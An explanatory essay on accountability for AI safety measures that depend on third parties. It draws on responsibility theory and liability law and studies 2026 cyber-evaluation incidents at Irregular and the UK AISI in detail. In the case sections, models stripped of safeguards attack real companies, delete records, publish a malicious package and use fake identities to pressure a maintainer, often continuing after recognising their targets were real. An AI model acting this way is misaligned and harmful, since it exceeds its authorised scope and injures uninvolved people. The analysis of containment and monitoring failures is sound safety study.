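# Accountability for AI safety measures that depend on third parties

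## What it means for a safety measure to depend on someone else

Many of the measures that keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe work only if someone outside the company that built the system helps carry them out. For example, a hospital might use an AI system that recommends treatments to its doctors. The developer, meaning the company that trains an AI model and decides how to release it, knows that the model will sometimes recommend the wrong drug. One protection against that error is a doctor who reads each recommendation and rejects the bad ones. But the doctor works for the hospital, and the developer does not train her or decide how many patients she sees in an hour. If she gets used to accepting every recommendation, she no longer protects patients from the model's errors.

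The doctor's check is a dependent measure, which is a safety measure that reduces risk only if a third party acts as expected. A third party is a person or body outside the developer's control whose conduct affects whether the measure works. The cases that follow involve several kinds of third party. Evaluators, including the contractors that ran cybersecurity tests in 2026, test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers request. Software owners and maintainers have to fix the flaws that an AI model finds in their code. Deployers use an AI system in their own work, and other companies build products on a model. Competing developers matter because a developer may promise to hold back only if its competitors do. In nuclear power, the firms that supply a power station's operator are also third parties.

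These parties have very different relationships with the developer. An evaluator often has a contract with it, a DNA company may never have dealt with it, and a competitor may profit from its caution.

### Four meanings of responsibility

Suppose the model recommends a drug to which the patient is allergic, the doctor accepts the recommendation, and the patient nearly dies. Who is responsible has at least four answers, because being responsible can mean causing the harm, having a duty to prevent it, having to explain it or having to pay compensation for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) discusses the same situation, in which everyone further up the chain relies on a clinician as the last check. It separates causal, role, legal and moral responsibility, a division that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

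Several parties caused the injury. Porter and colleagues suggest a test that counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Under this test, a party can be a cause without being the main one. Neither the model's error nor the doctor's approval would have hurt anyone without the other. The hospital's decision to install the system also belongs in the set.

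The duty to prevent the injury fell most directly on the doctor, since checking was her job. Whether it was fair to give her that duty is a separate question. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clearly stated, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of a duty that nobody can perform is requiring the person inside a self-driving car to take over instantly. A doctor with four minutes per patient and a manager who tells her to trust the system is not much better able to perform her duty.

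Political scientists usually use "accountability" to mean having to explain one's conduct. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a developer that posts a safety report online has not accounted to anyone unless a particular body can question it and consequences can follow from its answers. In the hospital case, the forum might be a health regulator, which would probably call the hospital to account even though the developer holds most of the records about why the model erred.

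Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or pay a penalty. Under vicarious liability, the doctor's employer may owe compensation even if it was not careless. In this case, the developer's model made the error, the doctor had a duty to catch it, the hospital has to explain it, and the hospital's insurer may pay the compensation.

The four can also fall on one person who is only partly responsible. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, despite what Porter and colleagues describe as well-documented engineering failures, so only the driver was held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues call a person in that position a "liability sink", typically the last human who could have stepped in and the easiest one to sue.

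### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this general difficulty the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. He rejected two common solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the group as a whole. He preferred to judge each person by whether their conduct was a cause of the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

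Thompson first wrote about the officials of a state. Dependent measures involve separate organisations with no common superior, which makes responsibility harder to assign. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) discusses a case of this kind, the explosion of a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, which killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. Engineers got approval to use riskier pipes and casings than company standards allowed. Halliburton carried out a cementing procedure known to be flawed. Transocean, which ran the rig, skipped a certification that might have caught the faults. When the rig exploded, the workers on it did not know who was in charge. The federal agency that regulated drilling was also responsible for promoting it.

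Thompson still thinks people can be held responsible, and much of his argument rebuts excuses. One is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". A developer makes this excuse when it releases a risky model because a competitor was about to release a similar one. If the excuse worked for one party, it would work for all of them, and nobody would be responsible for anything that several people were willing to do. Thompson accepts a second excuse, ignorance, only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Ignorance does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were likely, even if she could not have foreseen the particular mistake. A developer that relies on hurried doctors to catch errors can therefore hardly plead ignorance when some of them stop checking.

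Even so, Thompson concedes that the blame individuals fairly deserve often adds up to less than the harm. His remedy is to name in advance someone responsible for overseeing the arrangement and fixing its faults, so that there is a person to hold to account next time. The overseer should be both independent and knowledgeable, which is a difficult combination to find because the people who know an industry best tend to come from it. His example is the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis that began in 2007. Investors relied on them to judge how risky complicated securities were, but investment banks pressed them for high ratings, and rating such securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. An evaluator that tests a developer's models and hopes for another contract faces similar pressure.

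### Four grounds for assigning responsibility

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, proposes four bases for dividing responsibility among organisations involved in a risk: each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control, and its capacity to prevent the harm. Contribution means creating the danger or increasing it. Knowledge covers what a party knew and, if Thompson is right about ignorance, what it should have known. Control is the power to direct the activity that led to the harm. Capacity to prevent is wider than control, since a party may be able to stop a harm that began elsewhere.

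In AI the four often point to different parties. Reed and colleagues describe developers who know their model's limitations but not how customers will use it, and organisations that know how they use the model but may never hear of failures found by someone earlier in the chain. Sometimes commercial confidentiality prevents parties from sharing what they know, and sometimes the party that created the risk has not noticed it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, add that a company can fine-tune a model (train it further for its own purpose) without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer may not know what the fine-tuning is for. They recommend that regulators look at the whole chain of risk behind a given use, not only at the AI system.

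A risk may also arise from how the parts of a system interact. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a mental health chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee types that they are feeling overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply based on that classification, so that a passing moment of stress leads to a formal report. Every component may have done what its owner intended, and each owner can typically see and control only their own component.

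The knowledge ground, which makes a party responsible for risks it knows about, gives that party a reason not to look for them. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that monitors its AI system thoroughly produces evidence that a regulator can later use against it, while a firm that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. Holding parties responsible for what they should have known reduces the problem, but someone then has to decide how thoroughly they should have looked.

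The sharpest conflict for dependent measures is between assigning responsibility by contribution and assigning it by capacity to prevent harm. The developer contributed by making the model, but the third party often has the last practical chance to stop the harm, even though it had no say in making the model and may earn nothing from it. Reed and colleagues would leave primary responsibility with the regulated organisation that uses the AI and add duties for those who supplied it. This is reasonable for a bank, which chose to use the system and already has a regulator. It is less obviously right for a DNA company or a volunteer who maintains free software, because neither chose to use the system.

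### Negligence and strict liability

Courts have two main ways to decide who pays for harm, one of which is negligence. To prove negligence, according to Porter and colleagues, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard of a reasonable person in that role, and thereby caused harm of a kind the duty covered. A developer that reasonably relied on a competent third party may therefore owe nothing.

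Under strict liability, the defendant pays for certain kinds of harm even if it took all reasonable care. The injured person must prove the harm, its cause and, for a defective product, the defect, but not carelessness. So relying on someone else, however sensibly, is generally not a defence in itself.

### From stated aims to statutory duties

Courts step in after a harm. Until then, a safety measure depends on how firmly each party has bound itself to do its part. Some parties make voluntary commitments, which they may change or drop without breaking a law or a contract made to secure them. Others have binding duties, which a court, a regulator or a contract partner can enforce. The table shows the grades within each category, using the hospital system as the example.

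| Grade of commitment | Who can enforce it | What follows a breach | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated aim.** The developer hopes that a doctor will check every recommendation. | Nobody | Criticism and some loss of trust | The developer, at any time |
| **Conditional commitment.** The developer will refuse hospitals that make no such check if its competitors refuse them too. | Nobody directly, unless the statement misled consumers | Often a dispute about whether the condition was met, then criticism | The developer; competitors can also keep it from ever applying |
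| **Unconditional public promise.** The developer will refuse such hospitals whatever its competitors do. | A consumer protection agency, if the promise misled consumers | Criticism; for deception, orders and sometimes payments | The developer, for the future |
| **Contract term.** The hospital agrees with the developer that a doctor will check. | The other party to the contract, and outsiders only in rare cases | Compensation, an end to the contract, sometimes a court order | Both parties together, unless the contract lets one of them do it alone |
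| **Condition of funding or access.** A public health fund pays for the system only where doctors check. | The funder, or whoever controls access | Loss of the money or the access, sometimes repayment | The funder or whoever controls access, within the law and any agreement |
| **Statutory duty.** A law requires hospitals to have a doctor check. | A regulator or a court, and in some cases the injured person | Fines, orders, sometimes compensation or prosecution | The legislature, or a regulator to which it has given the power |

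A condition of funding or access binds only those who want that funding or access. A hospital that can buy the system with its own money may ignore a health fund's terms.

In the United States, a company's public promises may be enforceable even if it made them voluntarily. In July 2023 the White House announced that leading AI companies had made voluntary commitments to manage AI risks. A law firm's commentary, Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could enforce them. According to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, the FTC told companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers regardless of how or where they made them. On July 1, 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI companies that may be steering their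 systems' behaviour against consumers' reasonable expectations. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

That test protects people who were misled by a promise. It is a poor fit for a bystander who never read the promise and is later injured by the product. A developer that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it has also probably deceived nobody.

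Contracts leave a different gap because the parties owe their contractual duties to each other and, as Porter and colleagues note, almost never to anyone else. If the hospital breaks its agreement to have doctors check, the developer can complain, but it may prefer to keep a customer. The patient usually cannot sue on that agreement.

Statutory duties also vary in strictness. Reed and colleagues distinguish duties to achieve an outcome from duties to take care. European data protection law imposes the first kind, and regulators have refused to let organisations use automation as an excuse. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected frauds. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument. In practice, though, regulators often publish guidance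 and treat those who followed it leniently. Reed and colleagues estimate that this makes an apparently absolute duty stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

### Whom experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries which actors should be responsible for AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The experts rated how responsible each of seven types of actor was for each of 24 risks, from privacy loss to AI-assisted weapons, on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about,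 so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. The researchers counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% equalled the median.

Developers of general-purpose models received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks. Governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) also received 4 to 5 on most of them. People who are affected by AI but don't use it received 2 to 3, although the experts judged them and AI users the most vulnerable. Experts agreed less about actors in the middle of the scale, and Saeri and colleagues describe users as at most moderately responsible in one passage and as moderately to highly responsible in another.

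The researchers say that spreading responsibility among many actors can add layers of protection, but it can also lead each actor to leave the job to the others, which is the problem of many hands again. They conclude that developers and governance actors should keep primary responsibility and that everyone else's efforts should supplement theirs.

This survey is decent evidence of what people who work on AI risk believe. The panel leaned towards universities and other research organisations. Of the 227 members who gave their type of employer, nine worked at a leading AI company and 12 in government, so the two groups that received the highest ratings had few members on the panel. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work with a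 grant and reviewed the design but, according to the researchers, did not influence the data or the analysis.

The study's bigger limits come from what it asked. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and collected a single rating for all three. A rating of 5 for developers could mean that they cause the risk, are best able to reduce it, or ought to act first. The ratings cannot be used to decide who should compensate a victim, and more data would not settle that, since the researchers regard disagreement about responsibility as largely a disagreement about values. They also did not ask which protective measures work. Their seven types of actor included no separate category for evaluators, DNA suppliers or software maintainers, so the study has no separate rating of how much responsibility each of these groups should bear.

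## Cybersecurity tests run by outside evaluators in 2026

Before releasing a new AI model, a developer usually tests whether the model could help someone break into computer systems. The developer runs some of these tests itself and leaves others to outside evaluators. In a common format, the capture-the-flag exercise, the evaluator hides a piece of data (the "flag") in a simulated company network and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. The developer normally switches off the safeguards that would make the model refuse, to learn what the model can do without them. A model without those safeguards should not be able to reach real systems, so the simulated network should be sealed off from the internet. When an evaluator builds the network, the developer depends on the evaluator for this safety measure.

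In 2026, containment failed repeatedly during tests at Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States that tests unreleased models for the largest developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached the internet during Irregular's tests and compromised outside organisations. None had to break out of the test environment, because its internet connection was open.

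### How the models reached real companies

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking its own tests two days later. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got internet access. By July 24 it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. They involved six runs, all in Irregular's environment.

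Four of the six runs belonged to one incident. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

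The July review had missed some transcripts, and in September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records, a detail missing from the July account. By then the company had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

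Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had been involved too. According to OpenAI (2026), its model attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Meta described a similar case, which Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Meta said that a third party's testing error gave its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access in July, and that the model altered a real website's database.

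Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after the model had taken hundreds of steps. The rate per run is low, but Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. At 1 in 10,000, an evaluator that ran 5,000 simulations on each of four models should expect two incidents. The rate also doesn't measure how much damage an incident does, and a single run put malicious code on 15 systems.

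### Who did what

The companies' accounts allow a rough division of the work.

| Task | Who did it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the models' cyber safeguards | The developers | They did so on purpose, to measure ability. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks. |
| Chose the fictional target's name | Irregular | Its background check missed a little-known real domain with the same name. |
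| Wrote the prompt saying there was no internet access | Anthropic, for its own tests. OpenAI does not say who wrote the prompt for its models. | The statement was false. |
| Configured the network | Irregular ran the environment, but nobody has said who made the faulty setting. | The connection to the internet was open. |
| Checked that the network was sealed | Apparently nobody | Anthropic says that careful checks beforehand would have helped to expose the problem sooner. |
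| Watched the logs | Apparently nobody in real time. Anthropic generally reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. | Irregular says that ordinary monitoring tools also flag the attacks that a test is supposed to produce. |
| Found the fault | Anthropic, on July 23 and 24 | The first known break-in had happened in January. |
| Told the other developers | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29. | Anthropic had told Irregular two days earlier. |
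| Told the victims | Anthropic contacted three organisations on July 27 and at first reached two. Irregular says it made sure that affected parties heard. | Neither of the two had noticed the break-in. |

Of the four grounds for assigning responsibility, control applies mainly to Irregular, which ran the network. Contribution applies to both companies, because the attacks needed both an open connection and a model without its safeguards. Knowledge is harder to assign because neither company knew that the connection was open, although Irregular was better placed to know about the network and Anthropic about the model. Nobody seems to have had the job of confirming that the connection was closed, and each company could assume that the other had checked. This is an example of the problem of many hands, even though only two organisations were involved.

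### "Misunderstanding" and "misconfiguration"

Anthropic attributes the internet access to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and a few paragraphs later to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. These explanations would divide the blame differently. A misunderstanding suggests that the two companies had different ideas of the intended set-up and that both failed to settle the matter. If it was a misconfiguration, both wanted a sealed network and somebody, most likely at Irregular, set it up wrongly.

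OpenAI mentions only a misconfiguration and says the tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Meta also blames a third party's error. Irregular says internet access was "unintentionally made available", but in the same article it argues that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test, since real attackers use the internet. It also promises to document each test's set-up more clearly to prevent future misunderstandings. These statements may mean that some of Irregular's tests had internet access by design and its customers did not know which ones. The contracts and set-up documents would probably show whether that is right, but none of the companies has published them.

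The accounts also differ on what the models were told about their targets. Irregular says the instructions gave the target's internal addresses as well as its name, and that nobody told the models to go outside the simulated network. Anthropic says none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both can be true, because telling a model where its target is does not forbid it from looking elsewhere. Irregular's account makes the models look disobedient, while Anthropic's puts more of the blame on its own prompts.

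Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about how many faults there were. Irregular says that the issue came from a single test scenario and that the later disclosures are not materially separate incidents. Anthropic says that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. The difference matters because an open connection across several scenarios suggests that Irregular had no reliable way of checking its networks, whereas one badly chosen name is a slip. Anthropic's account fits the known events better, because the PyPI package and the scan of 9,000 targets had no apparent connection with the shared company name. Irregular's article does not discuss the package.

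### What Anthropic accepted

Anthropic wrote in July that many factors had contributed, but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It linked this approach to the blameless postmortem, a software engineering practice of investigating failures without looking for a culprit, so that people have less reason to hide mistakes.

Anthropic committed to securing every part of its testing process, including the parts that partners run, monitoring transcripts continuously, and examining its vendors more rigorously. It acted on much of this by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, building a system that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and moving its own high-risk tests to stronger isolation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, and that a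 company-wide security effort in the spring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

Anthropic has treated the fixes as its own, but it has not said that it was mainly responsible for the break-ins. In the same August post, it wrote that its internal security was not a contributing factor. This claim is true in the narrow sense that no model broke through Anthropic's own defences, but it is less convincing if security includes deciding how carefully to check a contractor's network before running a model there without safeguards.

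In its July statement, Anthropic said that it was working with the affected organisations "to remediate", which in security work usually means closing holes and repairing damage. It did not mention compensating them for their investigations, their lost records or the cost of warning their customers. OpenAI's and Irregular's accounts do not mention compensation either. The companies may have paid privately, since businesses often settle such matters in confidence.

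### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident in the same month, but it had deliberately given the models internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. With the developers' permission, it also switched off their filters against cyber misuse.

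AISI ran one exercise 122 times across seven models. It counted 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. It found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

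AISI itself decided to allow the access, so there is no dispute about who left the connection open. AISI says that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also acknowledges that its monitoring was not designed to follow a test as it ran, and that errors in some prompts led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. OpenAI points out that the prompt named the networks that the model could attack and several that it could not, but AISI had not explained how the model could use the open internet.

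The caution of outsiders who had never heard of the test prevented the worst outcome. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. These people were, in effect, the last safety measure of a government test. They had some capacity to prevent the harm, but none of the other three grounds for responsibility applied to them.

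AISI is part of a government department whose ministers have to answer questions in Parliament, while Irregular is accountable mainly to its customers. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### How much the models' own conduct contributed

A model cannot owe a duty or pay compensation. But a developer trained it, so the more an attack resulted from the model's own tendencies, the stronger the case for holding the developer responsible as well as the evaluator.

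In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which training has not made a model behave as intended. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so they arguably had reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In September it revised this view, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. After a longer investigation, it identified two faults in the models, biased reasoning (reading the evidence selectively to justify continuing) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

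Much of the evidence comes from replays, in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident, changed the information it had and recorded what it did. Clearer signs that its internet access was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

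Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added hints that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. The research model that stopped by itself may have done so by luck, since it continued in most replays.

AISI reached similar conclusions about its own incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. With all 16 included, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked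 in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

Anthropic's parallel study suggests that the timing of a warning matters a great deal. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that an explicit warning before the attack reduced the share of replays in which Mythos 5 began it from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted clear evidence that its targets were real. A plain statement at the start might therefore have prevented most of these attacks, which makes whoever wrote the prompt partly responsible. But according to Kumari, three other models began the attack in only 0% to 13% of comparable replays, so Anthropic's training of Mythos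 5 mattered too.

All these experiments ran in simulations, so a model that called its targets simulated was correct, and it is hard to know how well the percentages carry over to the real internet. The direction of the findings is more convincing, partly because Anthropic gave up an earlier explanation that it had an interest in keeping. The findings also fit poorly with Irregular's view that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour.

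The faulty set-up was also a cause of the incidents at Irregular. Anthropic still believes they would not have happened if the networks had been sealed as intended. Under the test from Porter and colleagues, the open connection and the model's recklessness both count as causes. The developer's fault does not excuse the evaluator, whose job is to handle models that nobody yet understands well. AISI (2026) says of its own work that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

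### Whom a breached company could sue

If the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted sought compensation, Irregular would be the most obvious defendant. It ran the network and chose the target's name, and it could have foreseen that a model told to attack a company of that name might attack a real one if it could reach it. Irregular says the company's site lacked several common protections, so it might argue that the company's own security was poor. In England and most American states, a victim's carelessness usually reduces the compensation but does not defeat the claim.

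In both countries, vicarious liability covers employees, but a client is usually not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor, meaning a business that does a job for the client and decides for itself how to do it. The usual justification is that the contractor controls the work and can insure against its risks. A claim against Anthropic would have to overcome this general rule. If Anthropic had only handed over a model and paid for a report, the rule would probably protect it from liability for Irregular's mistakes.

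Clients are not usually liable for a contractor's negligence, but in many American states they can be if the work carries a "peculiar risk" that they should have recognised. Such a risk differs from everyday risks and calls for special precautions. Turning off a capable model's safeguards and telling it to attack a network seems to fit this description, and sealing the network is the special precaution.

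English law has a narrower exception. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934), a company hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema, and their magnesium flash set fire to the curtains. The Court of Appeal held the company liable to the cinema's owner but allowed it to recover the money from the photographers. In 2008 the same court said the exception should cover only work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take.

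Anthropic's belief that a sealed network would have prevented the incidents would therefore help the company in England, because it implies that the work is safe with proper precautions. In the United States, a victim could cite the same belief against the company as evidence that the work needed a special precaution and did not get it.

The victim's better argument is that Anthropic was itself negligent. The contractor rule does not protect a client that chooses an incompetent contractor, gives it bad instructions or carelessly exercises the control it kept over the work. Anthropic trained the model, removed the safeguards and wrote a prompt that was false about internet access and set no limits on where to search. It also failed to notice a break-in from January until August. Anthropic may have been more than a client, since it describes the tests as its own evaluation runs and Irregular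 as the supplier of the environment.

Anthropic could reply that it reasonably relied on a specialist that its competitors also used, and that its methods were normal. AISI supports part of this defence, saying that disabling filters and allowing internet access were common practice in testing advanced models. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they can find that a whole industry has been careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though most tug owners did not supply them. Thompson's point about ignorance also applies, since Anthropic should perhaps have known that contractors sometimes misconfigure networks.

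Even a victim who proves negligence may not recover much. Courts in both countries are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and it is uncertain whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets victims sue over unauthorised access if they have lost at least $5,000, but it generally requires intent. Anthropic intended its model to break into a fictional company. Courts have not yet decided whether that amounts to intending to break into a real company with the same name.

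Evidence is another problem. Lowenstein, an American law firm, points out that the affected companies did not detect the break-ins and that the party responsible for the incident held the main records. Some victims learned of the break-ins only months later, when Anthropic told them. The firm advises businesses to check whether their agreements with AI developers and evaluators require notice of such incidents. That is sensible advice for customers, but the companies that Claude attacked apparently had no connection with the tests, so such an agreement is unlikely to have covered them.

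The victim could at least quote Anthropic's public statements, including its July statement that measures at both companies could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. American courts generally do not accept safety improvements made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, so Anthropic's fixes should not count against it, but that rule less clearly protects the July statement. If Anthropic did have to pay, its contract with Irregular would probably determine whether it could recover any of the money.

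### Whether Anthropic's practices bind evaluators

On August 31 Anthropic said that it had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It had resumed outside tests with these in place, and said that it was following them internally as well. The main ones are:

- Run tests in an isolated environment without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of scope.
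- Before an evaluation, have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution. A model that cannot complete its task often looks for another way to do so.
- State in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed. The limits should be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim like "You do not have internet access" may turn out to be false.
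- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, and end any run that goes out of scope.

These address most of the failures at Irregular and AISI. They are less clear about who has to confirm that a network is sealed. The wording suggests that the evaluator does, but leaves open whether Anthropic will check as well, and an unchecked assumption that a network was sealed was much of the original problem. Meta's promise is firmer on this point. Kumari reports that Meta will require independent verification that test environments are isolated.

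In August Anthropic "asked" evaluators to commit to the practices. By September it was calling them requirements that partners "must meet" before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, which makes them a condition of access under the grades of commitment set out earlier. Anthropic decides who gets an unreleased model, so the practices are in effect binding on any evaluator that wants to keep working with it. A company like Irregular, whose business is testing such models, has a strong reason to comply.

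The practices bind evaluators only as far as Anthropic chooses to enforce them. Neither statement mentions contract terms, inspections or penalties. Anthropic could waive a requirement when a release is close, and cutting off an evaluator would deprive the company of test results it wants. The threat is even weaker against AISI, which does not depend on Anthropic's fees and whose tests lend the company credibility. The owners of systems on the open internet have the most to lose from a poorly isolated test, but they cannot enforce the practices.

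Better contracts would solve part of this. A commentary in SC Media argues that most testing contracts cover only a particular engagement and should also cover the infrastructure behind it. It recommends three terms: a dated record of each run, including its network settings; notice of any serious fault in a shared environment, even if the evaluator finds it while working for another client; and a right to ask which past runs the fault affected. OpenAI learned of the problem at Irregular two days after Anthropic had reported it. Nobody has said whether a contract required Irregular to pass the news on.

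Stricter requirements may expose Anthropic to more liability. The more it dictates how evaluators work, the more easily a victim can argue that it kept control over the work and exercised that control carelessly. This gives developers a perverse incentive to ignore their evaluators' methods, because doing so makes them look more like ordinary clients. The incentive is probably weak in practice, since a client that ignores an obvious danger can also be negligent.

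The new caution may also make the tests less realistic. Semafor reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new process for containing them. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reported in November that Anthropic had temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access. If Irregular is right that such tests are less realistic without the internet, developers may underestimate what an attacker could do with their models and release them with safeguards that are too weak.

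### METR's investigation

Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both organisations agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

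METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026. Its November 5 report covers how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the incident investigation. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts for an independent review. Irregular has promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely but has not given a date. OpenAI plans to take part in the white paper, which is supposed to cover future practice and so may not explain who was at fault in 2026.

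METR only partly meets Bovens's definition of an accountability forum. It can question Anthropic and judge its conduct, but it cannot fine the company or order it to compensate anyone, and it needs Anthropic's consent to continue past the agreed period. Its access may also be too narrow to settle the main factual dispute, which is how the connection came to be open. The agreement covers Anthropic's transcripts and staff, but the relevant records are probably at Irregular.

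## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the enforcement of safety statements

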